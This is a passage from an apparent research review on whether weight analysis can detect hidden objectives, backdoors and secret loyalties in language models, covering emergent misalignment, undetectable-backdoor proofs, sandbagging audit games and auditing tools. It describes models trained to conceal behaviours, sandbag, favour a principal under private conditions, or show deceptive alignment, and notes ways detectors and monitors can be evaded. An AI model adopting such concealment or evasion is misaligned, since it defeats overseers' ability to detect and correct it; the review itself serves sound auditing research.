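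In one study, researchers trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods searches the weights for the trigger instead of the behaviour, and it often ranked the trigger first or second. But it ranked the trigger just as high in the controls, so a high rank showed only that the model had learned to recognise the phrase, not that it had a backdoor. A developer can train such controls for its own fine-tuning if the base model is clean.

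### Comparing a model with a panel of others

An auditor can also compare models with different architectures by running them on the same text. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (July 2026), Wu and Che proposed describing a new model using features learned from a panel of other models. An auditor needs the new model's weights to run it and record its activations, but the comparison uses the activations and doesn't analyse the weights directly.

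They used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo. They ran four of them on the same text and learned a shared list of 65,536 features, the atlas. For any piece of text, the atlas gives a list z of how active each feature is. They then fitted a matrix D that predicts the fifth model's activations h from z. The residual is whatever the prediction misses:

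r = h − Dz

A second list of features, learned from r alone, describes what the target does that the panel's features don't explain. Wu and Che built one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, each time treating the excluded model as the target.

The researchers used LoRA to give each target three hidden objectives, one at a time: promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's theory of epicycles, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The top-ranked residual feature matched the planted objective on both targets. On Mistral, the objective ranked twelfth on average when features were learned from the target alone, and ninth when the target was compared with just one other model. Suppressing the leading residual features during generation cut the planted behaviour from 100 per cent of test answers to zero, though it could also make the answers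 generic.

Wu and Che had to know how to bring out the objective, because they ranked the features by comparing answers that displayed it with control answers that didn't. An auditor who had such answers would already have found the behaviour, and the method would mainly help explain it. The three objectives were also conspicuous and came from small adapters. A model that concealed its loyalty during the audit might produce no useful answers to compare.

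The method also found features in Qwen's residual that nobody had planted, related to emergency powers, media suspensions and law-and-order arguments. Suppressing these features reduced refusals from 100 to 64 per cent on one selected set of political prompts, and law-and-order framing from 100 to 42 per cent on another. Wu and Che stress that the features are unusual only relative to the other four models, all of which they describe as Western-trained. The same features might have counted as normal if Qwen had been compared with a different panel.

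The choice of panel would matter even more for a frontier model. Other developers are unlikely to share their best models' activations, so an auditor might have to use weaker public models. Even in these tests, the residual lists for ordinary text contained 2,939 active features for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen. A frontier model's residual would also include abilities that the weaker models lack, and the auditor would have to distinguish a hidden objective from all of them.

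## Does a learned objective leave the kind of mark that a trojan leaves?

Even with a large labelled population of models and a clean model for comparison, a weight-space classifier could fail if hidden objectives don't change the weights in any consistent way. Nearly all the successes so far have been in detecting trojans, and there are reasons to think trojans are a poor stand-in for objectives.

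### The mismatch argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A simple trojan ties one trigger to one output. The tie has to be strong enough to override what the model would otherwise do, and building it changes the weights in a distinctive way that a classifier can learn.
2. An objective works through knowledge and planning that the model uses for everything else. A model loyal to a government relies on the same facts about that government as a clean model answering questions about politics. Training has little to build, and whatever it changes is mixed with ordinary abilities.
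3. A trojan has a clear label, because anyone who knows the trigger can insert it and see whether the planted output appears. An objective is a description of behaviour across many situations, and very different weight changes could produce behaviour that fits the description.

If all three are true, a classifier's success at detecting trojans is little evidence that it could detect objectives. Training it on examples of objectives might not help either, since the examples might have nothing in common for it to learn.

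The claim about how classifiers detect trojans is the least certain. Huster and colleagues could not explain why their features work, and TrojAI's detectors did almost as well on trojans that often failed to activate. If the classifiers detect something other than a strong link between trigger and output, we can't say whether a learned objective would have it too.

The claim that an objective reuses existing abilities is more plausible. A capable model could probably act out a secret loyalty without being trained to, if it were instructed to serve a certain government and act when a code word comes up. It can already predict what the government would want and how a loyal agent would behave. But this doesn't show that a trained loyalty would be hard to detect. If the model already has the abilities it needs, training may only have to make a small change that activates them, and a small, concentrated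 change could be easier to detect than a large, diffuse one.

A lasting goal may also take more training than the prompt suggests. Teaching a model to pursue someone's interests in situations unlike its training examples is probably harder than teaching it to write gibberish after a trigger, though it's unclear how much harder. Unlike a simple trojan, a loyalty requires the model to treat one principal differently from comparable people or organisations. That could leave its own mark, but a classifier would have to distinguish it from ordinary knowledge about the principal, which clean models also have.

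### Between a trojan and a loyalty

Many cases fall between the two extremes. Forethought's research agenda sorts loyalties by how widely they activate and how varied the resulting actions are, which gives four combinations.

| | One fixed action | Actions the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Activates rarely** | Writes gibberish after a trigger string | Helps its principal in any way it can after a password |
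| **Activates widely** | Recommends one company's product whenever a product is relevant | Looks for ways to help its principal in every task |

The mismatch argument applies fully only to the bottom right corner, where an objective has neither a rare trigger nor a predictable output. A password-triggered loyalty still needs a link between the password and the change in behaviour, and that link might look like the trigger half of a trojan. A model that always recommends one product has no rare trigger, but its output is predictable. Petrowitsch and colleagues could often find a word naming the planted behaviour among the tokens that a weight change promoted, and the same method might find the product's name.

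The loyalties that Lamerton and Roger trained, which favour a politician under a private condition, belong near the top of the table, between the two columns. An attacker has a reason to stay near the top, because a model that acts in every conversation gives people more chances to notice, and a reason to move right, because a fixed action is useful in only a few situations. A goal that nobody planted has no attacker to keep it narrow, so it could fall anywhere in the table.

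### A goal that reached beyond its training examples

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) built one of the clearest examples of a broad objective. They first trained a language model on synthetic documents about supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and not to reveal that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit flaws that it had encountered only in the documents. It had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, rather than a list of separate habits.

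This supports the claim that objectives work through general knowledge. The model's behaviour in a given situation depended on what it had learned about reward models from its training documents, so the same objective could produce new behaviour if the model were trained on documents about another flaw. Much of the weight change may also store the content of the documents rather than the objective of exploiting the flaws they describe, so a classifier trained on such models would be prone to recipe leakage.

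Marks and colleagues then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective or how it had been trained. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all uncovered the objective. Their techniques included searching the data, provoking revealing answers, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not uncover the objective.

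So auditors can find evidence of a broad objective. But the successful teams did not classify weights, and the training documents openly described the flaws. An accidental goal might not leave such a clue. On a model of this kind, Shenoy and colleagues' adapter brought out some of the behaviours but never the objective behind them.

### Small changes with broad effects

The best evidence against the mismatch argument comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model then gave misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers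 presented the same kind of code as material for a security course. The model seems to have learned something about the intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

How large a weight change does such a broad shift need? In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with LoRA adapters of different ranks and with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. They asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code and counted the answers that were coherent and misaligned.

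| Training method | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% |

The smallest adapter, at rank 1, had the broadest effect, although it stores only 8,192 numbers for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. The individual figures are rough, since rank 32 came out at 3.4 per cent in another comparison in the same paper, but full fine-tuning stayed close to zero in every repetition.

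Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to build a dedicated mechanism for writing insecure code, so it uses a "persona direction" already in the model, a direction in the activations associated with misaligned answers. In their account, training with more capacity builds the narrow skill without involving the persona direction. Consistent with this, the low-rank weight changes from insecure code aligned with the persona direction 3.7 times as strongly as a random baseline. The figure was 1.7 for low-rank training on secure code and 1.4 for full fine-tuning on insecure code.

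This is a mark of a broad disposition in the weights, which the mismatch argument would not lead us to expect. An auditor could compare a suspicious update with the persona direction and look for an unusually strong match. Measures based only on singular values could not distinguish a rank-1 update that teaches misalignment from a harmless one, because every rank-1 update has one non-zero singular value, and so has a concentration of 1, a stable rank of 1 and an entropy of 0.

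The result may not generalize. In the 14-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, training on insecure code produced misaligned answers at most about 2 per cent of the time at any rank. The effect also changed with the training data. When Drake and Eberstadt used bad medical advice instead of insecure code, the fully fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 22 per cent of the time. They then reduced that weight change to its strongest directions and added others back in steps. Misalignment rose gradually and approached its full level only after they had restored many directions. They call this version of the disposition "distributed and high-rank", which is close to what the mismatch argument predicts.

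The same kind of broad misbehaviour can therefore come from a concentrated or a spread-out change, depending on the data and training method. An objective that a frontier model learned during its developer's own training isn't necessarily confined to a small adapter, so the medical case may be the better guide.

### Machinery that clean models also have

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found more evidence that a broad disposition can depend on a small part of a network. They identified a sparse set of weights that contribute to emergent misalignment and set them to zero before fine-tuning. This reduced misalignment on other subjects, while the models could still learn the narrow task. In most cases, zeroing weights identified using one type of harmful data also reduced the misalignment caused by another type.

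These weights are in the model before the harmful fine-tuning begins, so finding them doesn't reveal whether a model is misaligned. The persona direction has the same limitation. Drake and Eberstadt could already read it in the base model, with an AUC of about 0.89, although pushing the base model along it mostly made the model incoherent. Both results show which parts of the network to examine, but to detect a hidden objective, an auditor would also need to know how those parts differ between a model that has the objective and one that doesn't have it but could acquire it.

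To find the weights, Orgad and colleagues also needed answers from a model that already displayed the misalignment, and an auditor looking for an unknown objective doesn't have such answers.

### Clear in the activations, faint in the weights

Nadaf found a large gap between what activations and weights reveal about the same disposition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the reckless persona, Nadaf gave the model identical responses twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. The difference in activations defined a subspace with only 4 of the 5,120 dimensions for each subject area.

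Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. The removal had a serious drawback, because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Still, few dispositions have such a clear and compact cause in the activations.

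Nadaf found that the same subspace accounted for only 0.3 per cent of the weight change, measured by the sum of squared entries, and that subtracting it did not selectively remove the misalignment. Preventing the weights from changing along the subspace during training barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6 per cent with the restriction and 26.7 per cent without it. When Nadaf edited the subspace out of the weights and measured the persona again, about 97 per cent of it had re-formed inside that subspace.

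The weights may still contain a mark. The edits targeted directions found in the activations, and these barely overlap with the directions in which fine-tuning changes the weights. Nadaf computed a different subspace from the weight changes of three misaligned models, and the misaligned models' updates were concentrated about a hundredfold in it. That is encouraging for classifiers, because they also learn from weight changes with known labels. But some of the concentration may arise because the subspace was derived from misaligned updates. An auditor would need to know whether harmless fine-tuning changes the weights in the same subspace.

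Weight-reading classifiers may raise false alarms. Nadaf estimated how strongly the first step of fine-tuning on various kinds of data would push a model towards misaligned answers. Insecure code pushed harder than the same code presented as educational, but ordinary chat pushed hardest, with a cosine of 0.023 compared with 0.019 for insecure code. The full fine-tuning updates of three models that were actually misaligned also pushed less than the first step on ordinary chat. A detector that scored weight changes by this measure would rank harmless chat training as the most suspicious.

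### One disposition or several?

A classifier needs its positive examples to have something in common. Drake and Eberstadt trained models on four types of harmful data. All four types produced models labelled "broadly misaligned" (for insecure code, only with LoRA), but the persona directions were mostly different. They compared these directions after whitening, a rescaling that keeps directions in which all activations vary widely from inflating the similarity. The cosine similarity was 0.27 for code and medical advice and between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other five pairs. Repeating the training on insecure code with a different random seed gave similarities of 0.75 to 0.84.

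Nadaf reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The activations of three models trained on medical, financial and sports advice shifted in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. However, Nadaf did not whiten the activations, and whitening reduced one of Drake and Eberstadt's similarities from 0.57 to 0.04. Drake and Eberstadt also took most of their directions from full fine-tunes, whereas Nadaf's three models were LoRA adapters from a single research group, so a shared training recipe could account for part of their agreement.

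An auditor could use a classifier trained on some kinds of misalignment to detect others if misaligned models share a direction. But if each kind has its own direction, the label "misaligned" groups together models that have little in common internally, as in the mismatch argument. Models loyal to different principals could differ at least as much.

Emergent misalignment is also only a partial substitute for a hidden objective. The models give bad answers more often than before, but they don't act on anyone's behalf, choose actions to reach a particular end, or hide their misbehavior. Even if such a disposition is sometimes easy to locate, a strategic and concealed one might not be.

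### What would decide between the views

Researchers could test the mismatch argument directly by training three groups of models from one base: models with secret loyalties, models that favour the same principals just as strongly but admit it, and models with simple trojans. They would need to train each group with several recipes, including full fine-tuning, to avoid recipe leakage.

One classifier would then learn only from the trojans, and another would learn from loyalties to some principals and face loyalties to others.

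| Trained on trojans | Trained on other loyalties | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Detects loyalties | Detects loyalties | Trojans and loyalties leave similar marks |
| Fails | Detects loyalties | Loyalties leave a common mark of their own |
| Fails | Fails | Loyalties leave no common mark that these classifiers can learn |

The middle result has a precedent among trojans. Z-PEFT did poorly on the Alpaca attack until its training set included examples of it. If loyalties behaved the same way, the mismatch argument would hold for existing classifiers but not for classifiers trained on better data.

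The researchers could also move step by step from the top left corner of the earlier table to the bottom right, keeping the behaviour equally strong, and record where the AUC begins to fall. They could also repeat Drake and Eberstadt's truncation test on loyal models. The number of directions needed to restore the loyalty would show how concentrated its mark is. If it took hundreds rather than a handful, a classifier would have to find a faint signal spread across the network.

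Some results suggest that broad tendencies such as compliance with harmful requests (Bao and colleagues) and sycophancy (Kundu) can be visible in weights. Both methods used references or instructions that specified the tendency, and none of the models had learned to conceal it. These results count against the view that only trojans leave marks, but they don't show that an unknown objective would leave one.

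### Must there be a mark at all?

An attacker might be able to plant a backdoor that leaves no usable mark. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that this is possible for certain models under standard cryptographic assumptions. In their setup, a malicious trainer delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets the trainer control the classifier's answer to any input by changing that input slightly.

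Their first theorem applies to any classifier, but it only limits what an auditor can find by submitting inputs, not by reading the weights. If secure digital signatures exist, an auditor who submits inputs without having the key cannot efficiently find even one on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

The other theorem does cover an auditor with the full weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs). The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the proof for ReLU networks assumes that a hidden pattern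 in random data is hard to find.

"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. For every efficient detector, the probability of flagging a backdoored model and the probability of flagging a clean one differ by at most a negligible amount ε. We can translate this into AUC. If the detection rate exceeds the false-positive rate by no more than ε at every threshold, then

AUC ≤ 0.5 + ε

With ε = 0.001, for example, the best possible AUC is 0.501. Labelled examples wouldn't help, because the guarantee holds even if the auditor knows the attacker's method. The auditor could use that method to make as many backdoored models as time allowed, and a classifier trained on them would still do almost no better than chance.

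A weight-space classifier therefore cannot work on these models, however good its training data is. But the theorem for auditors with full access doesn't extend to frontier models, which are deep transformers whose layers all learn during training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether anyone could backdoor other popular training methods in the same way. They also suggest that an attacker who can only poison the data would probably leave detectable traces. Their backdoor also isn't a hidden objective, because it changes the model's answer only when someone with the key alters the input.

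### When defence is possible

Because of these results, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task for the defender than judging a model in isolation. The defender receives the model and one input, and has to decide whether the input is the trigger.

They set this up as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a clean function, and a trigger is then drawn at random. The attacker then produces a backdoored function that differs from the clean one on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to decide which pair it received.

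Defence is possible because the trigger is random. If attackers could pick the trigger, they could choose the pair of functions so that neither looked more natural than the other. An attacker who must handle any trigger usually has to produce a function that is slightly unusual for its class.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the class can label in every possible combination, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in 10 million, dε is 0.0001 and the defender nearly always wins. If it affects one input in 1,000, dε is 1 and the defender may do no better than chance. The winning strategy is to learn several new functions, each from examples of the suspect function's answers, and check whether their majority answer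 on the given input matches the suspect function's.

That strategy can take exponentially long. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class of functions. No efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, they show, assuming that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that two with the same behaviour become indistinguishable. An attacker can use this scrambling to hide a trojan in any class of functions rich enough to allow it.

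In one of their examples, reading a model has an advantage over testing it. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to its input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most a 1,000/2²⁰ chance, or about 0.1 per cent, of passing through 20 or more questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve a leaf this deep, in either the original tree or the altered one. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches one, without running the tree on other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the tree computes its answer. They give few other examples, and nobody has found an equivalent of leaf depth for a large neural network.

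### Why neither result settles the case of ordinary training

The two papers are about what a malicious person could do with full control over some part of the model. Most threats to a frontier model involve less control. For example, someone who poisons public web pages can't choose the random numbers used in training or write weights directly.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this restriction matters. Its theorem concerns attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples, such as the response attached to each prompt. If ordinary training can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger from those examples, then a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the poisoning won't install it. In experiments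 on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at the level of chance when it was hard.

The theorem rules out one kind of perfect disguise, but it gives a weight-space classifier limited help. The defender needs inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and an auditor who had them would already know about the trojan. Kaneko notes that reconstructing the rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. The theorem also does not cover an insider who edits the weights or an attacker who tailors the poisoned inputs to the secret rule.

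An unintended goal differs from all these cases because nobody is trying to hide it. Christiano and colleagues discuss this in connection with deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate only when it notices signs of training. They point out that their game doesn't describe this well, because no attacker has to cope with a random trigger and the behaviour comes from the architecture and the training data. The learning-based defence is also doubtful here, since a similar learning process produced the problem.

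According to the paper that presents the impossibility proof, ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic scrambling used in the proof. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs, and making the weights look clean to an auditor doesn't improve those outputs. An accidental goal could therefore leave a mark that a careful attacker would have removed. The developer may also have the full training record, which could help explain what is unclear from the weights alone.

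But a goal that nobody has disguised can still be hard to read. Christiano and colleagues think it much more plausible that a trained model is obfuscated in an informal sense, because neural networks are so hard to reverse-engineer. The conjecture about spare capacity is another reason for concern, because a network with more weights than it needs can spread a change thinly across them even if nobody meant to hide it.

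Learned objectives may not stay undisguised once developers use weight-based detectors. Suppose a developer trains many versions of a model, discards those that a classifier flags, and releases one that passes. If several versions have the same hidden goal, those that pass will be the ones whose weights happen to show it least. Adding the classifier's score to the training objective would have a stronger effect, because training would then directly reward weights that the classifier doesn't flag. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping the detector out of training and recording how many flagged versions it discarded before one passed.

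## What would weight analysis add to an audit of a frontier model?

A developer can keep a weight-based detector out of training and reserve it for audits. Auditors already have tools that prompt a model, read its activations or search its training data. The detector is worth adding only if it finds problems these tools miss, or finds the same problems with less effort.

### Models trained not to confess

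Shenoy and colleagues tested introspection adapters on the 56 models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the models flatter every user. Others hide messages about AI welfare in their output, but only when the context suggests that they are writing synthetic training data, so this behaviour appears much less often.

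The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. The models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers had a language model rewrite these confessions without the admission and trained the models on the rewritten answers. They also made a more secretive version of each model by penalising the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two teaching methods and two kinds of secrecy training gave 56 models.

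An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It could always chat with the model, and it again had ten guesses.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
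| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second language model to write the varied prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques scored about 35 per cent, no better than chat alone.

The white-box tools all read or altered activations, and none did as well as the best black-box tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models taught from documents and given the milder secrecy training, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on the more secretive models. The introspection adapter reached 59 per cent in separate runs, roughly level with the best black-box tool.

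The agent made poor use of what the tools found, which was part of the problem. For a model that writes code to pass tests without solving the task, one tool found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. A trojan score contains far less information than those features, so an agent with only the score would still have to find the behaviour by prompting the model.

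### Loyalties that prompting missed

Lamerton and Roger found a larger gap in black-box auditing. They tested loyal versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When the private condition held, each model favoured its principal in about 70 per cent of test conversations. Without the condition, it did so in at most 2.5 per cent, and it almost never favoured a different politician.

They tried each of five fixed black-box techniques 30 times. These included asking the model directly, writing the start of its answer for it and having it write the user's messages. The table gives the detection rate of the best technique.

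| What the auditors knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The condition but not the principal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal but not the condition | 10% | 17% | 13% |

Knowing the condition alone didn't help, and the best rate was 17 per cent, or only 5 of 30 attempts. Petri, which holds whole conversations with a model, never brought out the behaviour when it wasn't given the principal. When it was given both the principal and the condition, it did so in 40 to 50 per cent of audits.

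Auditing every pairing of 50 possible principals and 40 possible conditions 20 times would take 50 × 40 × 20 = 40,000 audits. A weight-based method that correctly narrowed the list to five principals would cut this to 4,000. Listing the tokens that a weight change promotes might narrow the list that far.

Checking the training data worked better than prompting. A language model rated 100 randomly chosen training conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were poisoned. That fell to 3 of 5 when 6.25 per cent of the data was poisoned, and to 1 of 3 when 3.125 per cent was.

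In each sample, two harmless conversations, about 2 per cent of the total harmless ones, also got the top rating. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms, and an auditor could easily miss a few hundred poisoned conversations among them. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may be able to write poisoned data that evades such monitoring. Weight analysis could be useful in these cases, or when the auditor doesn't have the training data.

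### The sandbagging game

False alarms were the main problem in the exercise that supplied Shenoy and colleagues' two sandbagging models (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team prepared these two models and three harmless ones, and gave two of the harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

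After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90 per cent for all three harmless models, and the only model it was willing to deploy, Cedar, was a sandbagger. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Training Cedar on a single correct answer improved its performance so much that the team raised its estimate of the chance that Cedar was sandbagging from 25 to 96 per cent.

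The blue team also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise deception in a model's activations. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks, but they also flagged the double negatives. A weight-space classifier could make the same kind of mistake, because fine-tuning also produced the harmless habits.

Looking at the weights might have helped with one of the harmless models, though. It was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with extra layers that passed their input through unchanged, which made it look larger than it was. These layers would probably stand out in the weights, and they would explain why the model performed no better than a small one.

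As in an audit of a one-of-a-kind model, the blue team had the weights but couldn't compute weight differences. It was not allowed to identify the original models or compare the suspects with each other. With so few models and one blue team, the results don't give reliable error rates for any method.

### Comparing outputs before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who does have the base model can learn a lot without analysing the weights. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores, called logits, that two models give each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

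Δᵥ(x) = ℓᵥ(x; fine-tuned) − ℓᵥ(x; base)

They suggest using the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 ordinary texts, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then count how many lists each token appears in. If "chocolate" is in 9,000 of the lists, fine-tuning has made the model more likely to mention chocolate, even in unrelated texts.

They tried this on a public copy of the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game, which had learned of 52 supposed biases of reward models. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the biases and included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Several versions of "AI" also ranked near the top, which hinted at what the biases had in common. Spanish and multilingual texts produced words for colours, which matched another bias, so the results depend on the texts as well as the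 model.

The method also worked when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Even with twice as much unrelated text as relevant text, it found more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' method, which uses activation differences. Kocher and colleagues recommend it as one of the first steps in any audit.

Diff Mining needs only the two models' logits, so a weight-based method would add to an audit only if it detected something Diff Mining misses. Narrow loyalties are a good test case. Training changed the weights of Lamerton and Roger's three main models, but on ordinary conversations their output probabilities barely differed from those of the original models, with an average divergence of 0.002 to 0.004 nats. Diff Mining might still work on them, since it can pick up changes in tokens that both models consider unlikely. Running both kinds of method on these models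 would show which detects more.

### Where a weight classifier could help

Screening uploaded adapters is the use closest to what researchers have already tested. AuditBench's agent writes 25,000 tokens per investigation, so investigating 100,000 adapters once each would take 2.5 billion tokens. If a classifier picked out the most suspicious 3 per cent, the agent would need only 75 million. Trojans are rare, so most flagged adapters would probably be clean, but each false alarm would add only one investigation. The hub would still need labelled adapters for each base model, and it would miss any trojan the classifier ranked below the top 3 per cent.

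A developer could also rank the checkpoints of a training run to decide which to audit first. Banerjee and Aarne recommend automated black-box and white-box tests at every checkpoint, but thorough audits are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. The developer could measure how the weights changed between checkpoints and start with the intervals that differ most from their neighbours. Many of these intervals would coincide with planned changes recorded in the training log, such as a new learning rate. The ranking would probably be more useful in post-training than in pretraining, where a few poisoned documents have little effect on the overall change in the weights.

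Weight analysis could also reveal a change that the developer's records don't explain. Suppose the developer logged an update as translation training, but the weight difference scores high on Bao and colleagues' measure of compliance with harmful requests. The score would be a good reason to check the update before releasing it, but it wouldn't prove tampering, because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards.

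### Detecting a swapped file

A cryptographic hash is a better way than a classifier to check whether someone has replaced an approved model. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The check therefore detects any replacement, including one that a classifier would label clean. The developer needs a separate hash for each approved version, since converting the weights to a lower precision also changes the file.

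Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating this check on the models a company is serving, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They say weights are much harder to verify during training, because they change constantly, leaving no stable version to compare them with. A matching hash doesn't show that the approved file was safe. If an insider tampered with fine-tuning before the company approved the model, the hash would still match, but weight analysis might detect the tampering.

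### After an alarm, and after silence

If a weight classifier raises an alarm, auditors should investigate. They could first check the training records for an innocent cause and score harmless models made with the same recipe to rule out recipe leakage. If neither check explains the alarm, they could use Diff Mining or an introspection adapter for clues about what the model has learned.

The auditors would then have to run the model to test these suggestions, using comparable people or companies as controls. Lamerton and Roger did this with their 7-billion-parameter model, using prompts that revealed the condition. The fixed techniques detected loyalty to the real principal in 18 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for four other politicians. Testing only the real principal would not have shown how much of the 18 per cent was background noise.

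If the alarm remains unexplained, the developer could retrain from an earlier checkpoint, or limit what the model can do and monitor it closely. In the sandbagging game, training on one correct answer per test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, so developers can sometimes remove a behaviour without reliably detecting it. Taylor and colleagues caution that sandbagging might be harder to remove if it came from a model's own goals.

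A classifier that raises no alarm may provide almost no reassurance. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of having a hidden objective, and the classifier flags half of the models with one and 5 per cent of clean models. If it doesn't flag this model, the chance falls to

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 2.7 per cent

But the classifier may not recognise this kind of objective. It would then flag such models no more often than clean ones, and a pass would leave the chance of a hidden objective at 5 per cent. Nobody has measured the detection rate on frontier models with hidden objectives, so a developer can't tell how much a pass should reassure them.

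### What developers report

Developers publish some white-box results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a section on "white-box model diffing", which means comparing the internals of two models. The earlier card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers a method that exaggerates the difference between two models' logits to bring out rare behaviours. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, also mentions white-box analyses of that model.

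OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment evaluations and a system that monitors all external use of the model with tools. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

These descriptions don't show that any developer runs a trained weight-space classifier on its frontier models, but developers may not publish all their internal checks.

Weight analysis could address some weaknesses of current audits. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that the card underestimates how often the model recognises a test. It also points out that most of the AI evaluators belong to the same model family, so they may agree because they share assumptions. A classifier that reads the weights without running the model would give it no opportunity to recognise a test, and wouldn't depend on a related model's judgement.

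### Outside evaluators' access to weights

Outside evaluators would need the final weights to use these methods fully, and many comparisons would also require the base model and earlier checkpoints. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model already in use inside the company might have tried to poison its successor.

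The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits and OpenAI with strong external testing. In September, the heads of both companies promised to go further by embedding evaluators with access similar to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says these evaluators could observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds its models.

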